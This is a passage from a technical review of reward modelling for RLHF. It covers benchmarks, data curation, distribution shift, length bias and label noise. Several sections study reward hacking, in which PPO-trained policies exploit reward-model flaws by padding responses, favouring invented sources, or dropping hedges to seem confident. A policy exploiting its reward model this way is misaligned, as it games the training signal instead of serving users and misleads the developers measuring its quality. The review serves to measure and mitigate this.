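The labelling method depends on the domain. For factuality, two language models must agree on whether a response is accurate. For precise instruction-following, the prompt includes a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u", and software checks whether the response meets it. A new domain called Ties has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether a reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to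 another. PPO would amplify any such preference, making the policy's answers less varied.

Scores fell by about 20 points on average, but some of the drop comes from the format, which requires picking the best of four responses instead of the better of two. A reward model that does this correctly 70% of the time must score the right response above each rejected one at least 70% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, it would have to get each right about 89% of the time, since 0.89³ ≈ 0.70. In practice the comparisons tend to succeed or fail together because all three involve the same chosen response, so the equivalent accuracy on pairs lies between 70% and 89%. A lower score therefore doesn't by itself mean that the reward model makes more mistakes per comparison.

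Reward models were weaker still at judging instruction-following. INF-ORM, which scored 95.1% on the original benchmark, picked the response that obeyed the constraint only 41.9% of the time. The best model in Malik and colleagues' results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 66.3% on instruction-following and 84.1% overall. The best general-purpose chat model used as a judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79.5%.

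Researchers were still using both versions in 2026. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests language models as judges on them but leaves out Ties, so its averages are not comparable with those on the full leaderboard.

### How Skywork and NVIDIA built better data

Liu and colleagues blamed the weak transfer of open reward models mainly on the models' training data. To improve the data, they started with public preference pairs from more than 40 sources and focused on correcting and selecting them.

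In the first stage, annotators checked pairs under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and have a language model run code, but had to make the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues then trained a reward model, tested it against the human labels and looked for unchecked pairs similar to its mistakes. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the labelled choice, the number of similar pairs they retrieved was

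$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5.\end{cases}$$

Each wrong prediction added eight new pairs, each narrowly correct one (p = 0.55) added four, and each confident correct one (p = 0.9) added one. Several language models labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered tens of millions more with no human involvement, leaving 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

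The resulting reward models transferred much better. The 8-billion-parameter version built on Alibaba's Qwen3 matched 70.6% of PPE's votes across all languages and 75.1% of its checkable answers, while the earlier open reward models in the same comparison reached at most 64.2% and 64.4%. The gain on votes may be partly due to the training data, because such a large pool of public data could contain prompts and preferences much like the Arena's. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had warned that leakage of benchmark data was a real possibility.

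NVIDIA paid people for 40,476 new comparisons to build HelpSteer3. More than 6,400 annotators took part. Those judging science needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people rated each pair of responses on a six-step scale, and they were not allowed to use a language model. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The published agreement is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but this filtering raises it, so it is a poor guide to how often two annotators would agree before filtering.

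Wang and colleagues report scores of 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices small errors regardless of length and formatting, and JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to hard questions. Both scores are nearly ten points or more above those of the best reward models in the papers that introduced the benchmarks. The RM-Bench score came from a model trained only on the multilingual pairs in their data, and the JudgeBench score came from one trained only on the English pairs. A model trained on all the pairs scored 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench.

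### Better data or larger base models

The newer reward models usually had both better data and better base models, so their results alone don't show how much each contributed. Some experiments changed mainly one of the two.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Benchmark | Change in accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Skywork data to Skywork V2 data | Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 73.1% to 84.1% | Malik and colleagues |
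| HelpSteer2 to all of HelpSteer3 | Llama 3.3 70B | RM-Bench | 77.3% to 78.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 to multilingual HelpSteer3 | Llama 3.3 70B | RM-Bench | 77.3% to 82.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B before and after chat training | Tulu and Skywork data | RewardBench 2 | 64.9% to 72.8% | Malik and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, both chat-trained | Tulu and Skywork data | RewardBench 2 | 72.8% to 76.1% | Malik and colleagues |
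| Qwen3 0.6B to 8B | Skywork V2 data | RewardBench 2 | 61.3% to 78.2% | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen3 0.6B to 8B | Skywork V2 data | PPE votes | 65.3% to 70.6% | Liu and colleagues |

New data and larger models both narrowed the gap. Skywork's new data raised a reward model's score by 11 points without changing its size, more than three times what Malik and colleagues gained by moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters. Size made a much larger difference among small models, and mattered more for RewardBench 2's questions of fact, mathematics and instruction-following than for predicting votes. Starting from a chat-trained Llama instead of a raw one of the same size also added almost eight points.

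Data seems to have mattered more than model size for agreement with people. Skywork's smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, matched more PPE votes than earlier reward models with 70 billion. Its newer base model may explain part of the difference, but the earlier models clearly weren't held back by their size. More data did not reliably help, though. HelpSteer3 is more than four times the size of HelpSteer2, but training on all of it improved the RM-Bench score by about one point. Training on only its multilingual data, a fifth of the total, did better.

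The gap has not closed completely. Skywork's Qwen3 8B model still misjudged a quarter of PPE's pairs with checkable answers, and those errors can't come from disagreement between annotators.

### Three kinds of shift, and the one inside PPO

Some of these failures occur because the test uses a different standard for the better response than the training data did, even if the text is familiar. SteamSHP-XL scored helpful responses higher where harmless ones were labeled better. NVIDIA's reward model trained only on code comparisons scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, probably because its annotators had considered comments and style, while JudgeBench's labels depend only on whether the code works. The remedy is to decide which standard the policy should meet and collect labels based on it.

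Even when the standard stays the same, the text can differ from the training pairs. For example, the prompts may be new. A group can largely avoid this shift by drawing its PPO prompts from the preference dataset. It can also measure the effect in advance by labelling a few hundred pairs on the prompts it plans to use.

The responses in a pair may also come from different models. UltraFeedback's came from 17 models of varying quality, and a reward model could do well on such pairs by recognising the style of the stronger models. In PPO a single policy writes every response, so the reward model can't rely on those differences in style. PPE's checkable pairs test for this problem better than RewardBench's Chat section does, because both responses in each pair come from the same model. A group can run the same test with responses from its own SFT model before PPO training starts.

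The remaining shift happens only during training, as PPO changes the policy that writes the responses. Suppose a reward model is right on 75% of ordinary pairs but only 40% of pairs in which one response cites an invented source. If such pairs make up 2% of the test, its accuracy is 74.3%, so the weakness is hard to notice. But the reward model scores invented sources too highly, so PPO makes them more common. Once they appear in half the pairs, accuracy falls to 57.5%, although the reward model has not changed.

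A static benchmark cannot measure how accurate a reward model is on the responses a policy writes during PPO, because the benchmark's responses existed before the policy did. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* argues that its 32 samples per prompt come close, since picking the best of 32 moves the distribution of responses about as far as PPO does. By the usual formula, the KL divergence (the distance that the KL penalty limits) is at most log 32 − 31/32 ≈ 2.5. But two policies can be equally far from the SFT model and write quite different responses. Best-of-32 can only choose among responses that the unchanged model already writes fairly often. If one response in 10,000 has a flaw that the reward model scores highly, a set of 32 will include it about 0.3% of the time. A PPO run that samples 100,000 responses will produce about ten with the flaw even if the policy never changes, and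 each high score makes the policy more likely to repeat it.

Measuring accuracy under this shift requires new labels on the policy's latest responses, like those Meta collected weekly. Without them, a group could test its reward model thoroughly before the run and still not know how accurate it was at the end.

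## Experiments on response length: what the reward models had learned

PPO changes a policy in whatever way raises its reward model score, so the changes are evidence of what the reward model has learned. In several early projects, the most visible change was longer responses, which researchers mostly dismissed as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues investigated whether the reward models caused the increase in length instead.

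The researchers trained policies for WebGPT, RLCD and StackExchange against reward models that had matched 61.5%, 80% and 70% of held-out labels, respectively. Each policy started as a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning. To run PPO on two graphics cards, they used low-rank adapters, which freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. The runs lasted 150 to 200 steps, with β at 0.04. OpenAI models with a variety of judging prompts then served as simulated judges, comparing responses to 500 held-out prompts per dataset.

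### How much of the gain came from length

Both the average score and the average length rose on all three datasets. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues calculated a non-length reward gain (NRG). They sorted the responses of the SFT model and the trained policy into bins 20 tokens wide, a token being a word or part of one. In each bin $b$ they subtracted the SFT model's average score from the policy's. They then averaged these differences, weighting each bin by its share of all the responses:

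$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right).$$

Dividing the NRG by the total rise in the average score gives the share of the gain that did not come from length.

Suppose short responses score 0, long ones score 1, and PPO raises the share of long responses from 20% to 80%. The average score rises by 0.6, but responses of a given length score no better than before, so the non-length reward gain (NRG) is zero. If PPO also added 0.1 to the score at every length, the total gain would be 0.7 and the NRG would be 0.1/0.7, or 14%.

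| | WebGPT | RLCD | StackExchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, SFT model | 100 tokens | 59 tokens | 203 tokens |
| Average length after PPO | 230 tokens | 94 tokens | 257 tokens |
| Total gain in score | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Non-length share | 2% | 27% | 53% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the gain came from writing longer responses. Length explained much less of the gain on StackExchange, but the SFT model there already wrote responses close to the length limit, so PPO had little room to gain from length.

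These shares are rough estimates. On WebGPT and StackExchange, few of the policy's responses were as short as the SFT model's, which left little to compare within each bin. When Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, the non-length share was 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on StackExchange. The method also counts the effect of anything that comes with length, such as a useful explanation, as a gain from length, because the longer response moves to a different bin.

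### Length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues then ran PPO without a reward model, using a formula that depends only on the number of tokens:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The score peaks at a target length $L$, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for StackExchange. With a target of 156, a 78-token response scores 0.5 and a 156-token response scores 1, whether or not either answers the question. Another comparison used the longest of eight responses from the SFT model, with no further training.

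| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | StackExchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
| Longest of eight SFT responses | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

The percentages are win rates against the SFT model's ordinary responses. The length formula did about as well as the learned reward models, given that a win rate from 500 comparisons has a standard error of about two points.

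The reward models had learned more than length. Always choosing the longer response would match 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, 63.1% of the RLCD labels and 59.6% of the StackExchange labels, well below the reward models' accuracy. But what else they had learned did not produce a policy that the judges liked better. This counts against Meta's expectation that improvements in a reward model carry over directly to the chat model.

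The judges did not always prefer longer responses, though. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length formula wrote 118 tokens on average and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight SFT responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. It discourages repetitive padding, which is unlikely under the SFT model, so the policy reaches the target length by adding description instead. The runs without the penalty fit this explanation on WebGPT and RLCD, where responses got longer but won less often. On StackExchange, all four methods won 57% to 59% of comparisons, so longer answers alone seem to have been enough.

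### Changing PPO or changing the data

To test whether PPO itself was making responses longer, Singhal and colleagues tripled β to 0.12, rescaled the scores using their recent average and spread, added a length penalty, and replaced overlong responses with others from the same batch so that PPO never learned from the overlong ones.

They also changed the preference data and retrained the reward models. Balancing removes pairs until the chosen response is shorter as often as it is longer, for each size of length gap. Random pairing adds 25% more pairs, which mark a rejected response to the right prompt as better than a chosen response to a different prompt. This should teach the reward model that an answer has to fit the question.

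| Change | WebGPT | RLCD | StackExchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no PPO | 42% (100 tokens) | 37% (59) | 42% (203) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 45% (120) | 43% (97) | 45% (250) |
| Reward scaling | 49% (128) | 41% (82) | 46% (249) |
| Length penalty | – | 44% (72) | – |
| Long responses dropped | 48% (127) | – | – |
| Balanced data | – | 44% (82) | 57% (148) |
| Random pairs added | 49% (139) | 44% (112) | 58% (256) |

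The win rates here are against standard PPO, and a dash means there was no usable policy. The changes to PPO usually shortened responses, but never to the SFT model's length, and none beat standard PPO. The length penalty and the ban on long responses often stopped the reward from rising at all. In the runs that worked, length still accounted for about the same share of the gain.

Balancing the StackExchange data had a much larger effect. Across eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy wrote shorter responses than the SFT model and still beat standard PPO 57% of the time. A preference for length among the judges can't explain this, because the winning policy's responses were 109 tokens shorter on average.

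Balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, though part of that drop is misleading because the longer response was still preferred more often in the test pairs. Random pairing raised accuracy to 72.6%. It left responses as long as before, yet the resulting policy won 58% of comparisons. The two changes moved accuracy in opposite directions but improved the policy by about the same amount.

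Balancing did not work on the other two datasets. On WebGPT it left the reward model with an accuracy of 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the policy lost to standard PPO. Discarding about half the pairs according to the reward model's confidence in them did not beat standard PPO on any of the three datasets. The StackExchange result shows that better-chosen data can remove a bias that PPO settings could not, but it does not show that balancing works in general.

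### Why the reward models relied on length

The longer response in a pair was chosen only slightly more often than the shorter one, so the strong correlations need an explanation. To look for one, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes through the data. After each pass except the first, they recorded the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's for every training pair.

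For most pairs, the average reward gap between the two responses stayed close to zero, so the reward models had learned little from them. Among the rest, the more strongly a reward model favoured the chosen response, the more often that response was the longer one. When it strongly favoured the rejected response, that response was usually longer too. A preference for longer responses therefore produced both the confident correct predictions and the confident mistakes.

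A reward model's confident mistakes do the most damage in PPO. WebGPT had the clearest link between the reward model's confidence and response length, and it also had the smallest reward gain from anything other than length.

Singhal and colleagues conclude that a few easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, can dominate training when the reward model finds no clear pattern in the others. Balancing may fail for the same reason. On a dataset like WebGPT, removing the length pattern leaves the reward model little to learn.

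### Whether favouring length was a mistake

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) designed the simulated judges in *AlpacaFarm* to imitate crowdworkers. In their tests, people preferred the longer of two responses 62% of the time, and the simulated judges 64%. These similar rates on ordinary pairs are weaker evidence that the judges would match people on responses from a policy that PPO has pushed towards length.

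*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) later showed how far a model can exploit such a judge. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo compare responses with a fixed set of its own. When they asked the same model for concise answers, it won 22.9% of comparisons, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. To correct for length, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the prompt and the difference in length, then set that difference to zero. The range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the corrected ranking.

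The win rates of 58% to 63% for PPO with learned reward models are therefore probably too high. Some newer judges still favour longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three language models favoured answers padded with filler, while a Claude model slightly disfavoured them.

Longer responses can also be better ones. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge altered versions of its own answers. The originals beat versions that repeated the answer three times or were full of unrelated detail, but lost to versions with more relevant information. The researchers argue that length affects the judge mainly through the amount of information in a response.

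Some of the added length in Singhal and colleagues' experiments may have been useful. Their SFT model for WebGPT wrote 100 tokens on average, while the responses in the dataset averaged 169. In one of their examples, the SFT model wrongly answers that a magnet will separate paper cups from plastic cups. The PPO policy correctly picks iron nails and aluminium nails, then explains in a paragraph why the other options are wrong. This is only one example, but it shows that a longer response can contain more substance.

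The experiments were also small, which leaves room for doubt. Reward models built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 were only slightly more accurate, but Singhal and colleagues did not train policies against them. They did find that DPO made responses longer on all three datasets, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. DPO uses no separate reward model, so this suggests that the preference data is a common cause.

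The bias also depends on what the preference data measures. A reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons gave somewhat lower scores to longer responses, with a correlation of about −0.3, which makes sense because a short refusal is often harmless. PPO against this model did not increase length, though the policy's outputs eventually became strange in other ways. By contrast, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong positive correlation between length and score for a reward model trained on HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness data together.

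### Corrections that keep useful length

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, repeated the WebGPT experiment with Vicuna-7B, another open chat model. Balancing again removed the correlation with length, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%. This time PPO produced a usable policy, with responses averaging 125 tokens. It lost 45% of comparisons with the policy from the ordinary reward model, won 25% and tied the rest.

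Bu and colleagues argue that balancing goes too far because some questions call for a long answer. Their reward model scores quality and length separately, and a third component estimates from the prompt how much length should count. Its accuracy was 63.2%, only a point above the ordinary model's, but the policy trained with it won 37% of comparisons and lost 28% while writing shorter responses. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, so a bias toward longer responses may explain some of the balanced policy's losses. They also found in early tests that PPO does not exploit length with every model and dataset.

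Overall accuracy can hide this kind of improvement. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that the chosen response was longer in 58% of their test pairs from Anthropic's data, which inflates the accuracy of a reward model that relies on length. Their correction raised accuracy on pairs where the chosen response was shorter and lowered it where the chosen response was longer, and overall accuracy fell slightly. They also found that scores rise steeply with length among short responses and level off among long ones, so a fixed penalty per token fits the bias poorly.

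Other methods try to separate length from quality during training. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) adds response pairs designed to isolate content from verbosity. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a term to the reward model's training that discourages dependence on length. In its PPO experiments, the added term worked better than subtracting a length penalty from an ordinary reward model's scores.

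### Length bias in newer reward models

Better training data did not eliminate the problem. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset and three language models used as judges. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, such as wordiness, jargon or vagueness, while changing the rest of the content as little as possible. The tested models preferred the wordier version about 60% of the time. Across five such features, they disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 39.4% of pairs.

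Some newer reward models have the opposite bias and favor shorter responses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models preferred correct solutions to school mathematics problems over incorrect ones, then repeated the test with the correct solutions made wordier but their answers unchanged. An older open reward model based on DeBERTa could not tell the original solutions apart, but often picked the correct one once it was longer. Several newer models, built from data meant to prevent length bias, became less likely to pick the correct solution when it was wordy. Training on such a model's scores could lead a policy to prefer short incorrect answers to long correct ones.

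Fein and colleagues reduced both biases by finding and removing the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates wordy from concise answers. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly changed, falling from 70.1% to 69.3%. When they used the corrected models to choose among 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, the share of correct choices rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Removing the overall correlation between length and score is not enough for PPO, which depends on differences between responses to the same prompt. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes a method that fits a curve to scores and lengths across many responses, then subtracts that trend from the scores. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues applied it to five reward models, and the average strength of the overall correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared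 responses to the same prompt on AlpacaEval, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones.

A correction can also shift the policy towards a different bias. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork V2 reward model, using GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to each prompt. As they increased a penalty on length, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, TriviaQA accuracy and stated confidence stayed at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the changes.

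The likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models already score it lower. Fein and colleagues found that their reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty. A length penalty further encourages the policy to leave such expressions out. The correction would have passed a test that measured only length, and none of the 30 published works on reducing bias that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed had measured the trained policy's confidence.

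## Experiments on label noise and methods for handling it

A reward model that favours long responses has learned a real pattern in its labels. Labels can also be wrong at random, and annotators disagree so often that many labels in the open datasets probably are. Unlike errors that follow a pattern, random errors partly cancel out because a reward model learns from many similar pairs.

### Why random errors can leave the ranking intact

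Suppose careful readers would prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and random mistakes reverse a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels. The preference that appears in the data follows the same formula as measured accuracy, with $p$ in place of the reward model's real accuracy:

$$\tilde p = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p, \qquad \tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big).$$

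As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $\tilde p$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$. With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the observed preference $\tilde p$ is 0.66, so a reward model that fits the data perfectly still scores A higher. But the score gap, which is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ under the Bradley-Terry model, shrinks from 2.20 to 0.66. The smaller gap doesn't change the reward model's accuracy, but it does affect PPO.

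This argument depends on having plenty of data. If only 60% of careful readers prefer A, the same noise lowers the observed preference to 54%. Telling 54% from an even split takes about six times as many labels as telling 60% from one. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the reward model must pool evidence across similar pairs. A large network can also memorise individual labels, including wrong ones, if it trains for long enough.

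### What happened when researchers added noise

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed randomly chosen labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. They conclude that accuracy holds up until 30% to 40% of the labels are reversed.

Their results at 30% are less reassuring. The reward models lost between 5% and 21% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs. A loss at the upper end is serious because it would take a reward model from a peak of 70% to about 55%, and guessing gets 50%. The largest loss was for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on HH-RLHF. On UltraFeedback and a set of Chatbot Arena votes, no model lost more than 8%.

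The reward models' predicted preferences also moved towards 0.5 as the noise increased, as the formula implies. They moved fastest for HH-RLHF and the Arena votes, and Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF was already noisier. That would make added noise more harmful, because the factors multiply. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, reversing 30% of all labels at random leaves a factor of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as reversing 40% of clean labels.

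Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, ran a similar test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training data | Test data | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 72.6% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
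| Skywork | RewardBench | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

Reversing a fifth of the HH-RLHF labels lowered the reward model's score by less than two points on either test. The same change to Skywork's carefully filtered data lowered the score by more than 14 points. The HH-RLHF model's apparent robustness on RewardBench may be partly because it had learned little that was useful there, since it scored only 66.5% without added noise.

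In HelpSteer2, annotators grade each pair of responses on a seven-step scale from −3 to 3. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced some of these grades with random ones and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the resulting data. With half the grades replaced, the model's average RewardBench accuracy fell from 84.3% to 75.7%.

Replacing half the grades with random ones reversed only about 21% of the labels, because a random grade has a three-in-seven chance of favouring the wrong response. Another 7% became ties. A fairly ordinary error rate therefore caused the drop of nearly nine points in accuracy. Replacing three quarters of the grades reversed about 32% of the labels, and accuracy was 72.2%.

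Afsharrad and colleagues also moved grades up or down by a single step, and accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. A one-step change can create or break a tie, but it can't reverse a preference between two responses. Accuracy was highest when they moved every grade, so differences of up to four points may be variation between runs. The fall to 80.4% with a quarter of the grades replaced is no larger than that.

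### Why errors that depend on the example are worse

All these experiments spread errors evenly, but real annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Suppose one response in a tenth of the pairs contains an invented link, and annotators who don't check links get 70% of those labels wrong. If every other label is right, only 7% of the dataset is wrong. But if 90% of careful readers would reject the invented link, the labels favour the response without it in only 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 34% of those pairs. The reward model therefore learns to favour invented links, and more data of the same kind reinforces that preference. A dataset with 30% random errors throughout would not have this effect.

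Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, express the same point as a property of the training loss. If $\rho(x)$ is the chance that example $x$ has a wrong label, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-\rho(x))\,L_{\text{right}}(x) + \rho(x)\,L_{\text{wrong}}(x)\big].$$

Where $\rho(x)$ exceeds one half, the wrong answer has more weight than the right one. The dataset's average error rate doesn't show whether such examples exist.

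Ambiguous pairs raise a related problem. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study the regret of a reward model, meaning the true quality lost by always taking the response it scores highest. For a reward model with average squared error $\delta$, they prove that

$$\text{regret} \le c\,\delta^{\,1/(3-2\alpha)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how clear the preferences are. When $\alpha$ is near 1, the best response to almost every prompt beats its rivals by a wide margin. Ignoring the constant $c$, a $\delta$ of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 when $\alpha$ is 0 and close to 0.001 when $\alpha$ is near 1.

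Random errors move every preference towards one half by the same factor, which worsens the constant but leaves $\alpha$ unchanged. Errors concentrated in certain pairs can move those preferences to one half or beyond, where the assumption behind the tighter bound fails. The theorem is only a loose guide to PPO because it gives an upper limit and concerns choosing the top response, as best-of-N does.

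### Ten reward models vote on each label

Adding noise does not identify the wrong labels already in a dataset. In *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, Wang and colleagues at Fudan University tried to find those in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same training pairs in different random orders, each starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For every pair they calculated the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's under each model, then averaged the ten differences:

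$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[r_m(x,y_c) - r_m(x,y_r)\big].$$

They call this average the preference strength. A large positive value means the ten models, on average, score the response labelled as better well above the rejected one. A value near zero means they score the two about equally, and a negative value means they score the rejected response higher.

About 25% of the training pairs had a negative preference strength, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. One pair about how to study for a test scored −5.86. A pair in which both responses ask what kind of running the user means scored 0.0027. Another pair scored 9.16 because the rejected response gave a singer's home address and the chosen one refused to.

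Wang and colleagues checked the measure against GPT-4's labels for held-out pairs. GPT-4's labels matched 16.4% of the original labels in the weakest group of 500 pairs and 95.6% in the strongest. In the group nearest zero, they matched 54.4%, not much better than guessing. The ten votes therefore help predict which labels another judge would dispute.

They then divided the training pairs into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on either of the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. The remaining tenths all produced useful reward models, but the model trained on the strongest tenth was not the best. Its training loss dropped quickly towards zero while its loss on held-out pairs rose, which suggests that it had learned surface patterns that made the training pairs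 easy.

The results for the bottom tenths are weaker evidence of wrong labels than they appear. These pairs were selected because their labels contradict the predictions of ten reward models, so a model trained on them will almost certainly contradict the rest of the data, whether the labels are mistakes or sincere choices by annotators with unusual tastes.

### Flipping and smoothing labels

The most direct way to correct a suspect label is to flip it. When Wang and colleagues flipped the labels in the weakest 20% of the data and retrained the reward model, its accuracy on held-out pairs rose substantially.

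Flipping a group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. Flipping the 500 labels with the lowest preference strength would raise agreement with GPT-4's labels from 16.4% to 83.6%, but flipping the group with preference strength nearest zero would lower it from 54.4% to 45.6%. A developer therefore needs a cutoff for which labels to flip, and a negative preference strength is only a rough guide.

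Label smoothing is more cautious. It treats each label as probably right, with a small probability $\alpha$ of being wrong (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the regret bound). If $d$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss becomes

$$L = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(d) - \alpha\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

The ordinary loss always falls as $d$ grows, so training never stops widening the gap. The smoothed loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 1-\alpha$, which means

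$$d = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the gap stops growing at log 9, or about 2.2. If it is already 4, training lowers it.

The smoothed loss equals the average loss from reversing a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels at random. This helps explain why the reward model's calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the UltraFeedback labels. The noise acted like heavy smoothing and made an overconfident reward model less confident.

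A small amount of smoothing gives little protection against a wrong label. Suppose the reward model correctly scores the rejected response 2.2 higher than the chosen one. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the score difference then has magnitude 0.9, and smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ only reduces it to 0.8. Smoothing helps more on pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. In the Fudan experiments, it clearly improved the model trained on the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences and kept its training loss from approaching zero. It had hardly any effect on pairs with almost no preference strength.

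### Adaptive margins

Wang and colleagues also used preference strength to set how large each score gap should be. Their printed formula subtracts the margin outside the sigmoid, after taking the logarithm. There it would be a constant, with no effect on how the weights change. The working form, which Meta used for Llama 2, puts the margin inside:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - \hat\mu(x)\big).$$

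If a pair's current gap is 2 and there is no margin, the predicted preference is 0.88 and the push to widen the gap is 0.12. With a margin of 3, the loss is computed as if the gap were −1, so the push rises to 0.73. A margin of 0.5 raises it only to 0.18. The reward model therefore learns large gaps where the ten voters found a large difference and small gaps elsewhere.

Meta had no voters, so it used its annotators' grades to set the margins. In one version, the margin was 3 for a significantly better response, 2 for a better one, 1 for a slightly better one and 0 for a negligible difference. Afsharrad and colleagues object that nothing in the data supports those particular numbers. They instead learn a set of thresholds along with the reward model. The thresholds divide the range of possible score gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and training maximizes the probability of the annotators'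 actual grades.

The comparison covered three base models and two datasets. On RewardBench, a symmetric version of the learned thresholds beat fixed margins in five of the six combinations and tied in the other, but it was the best method overall in only three. Weighting the loss by the strength of the preference sometimes did better, as did a form of smoothing that treats the strongest preference grade as 95% certain and the weakest as 65%.

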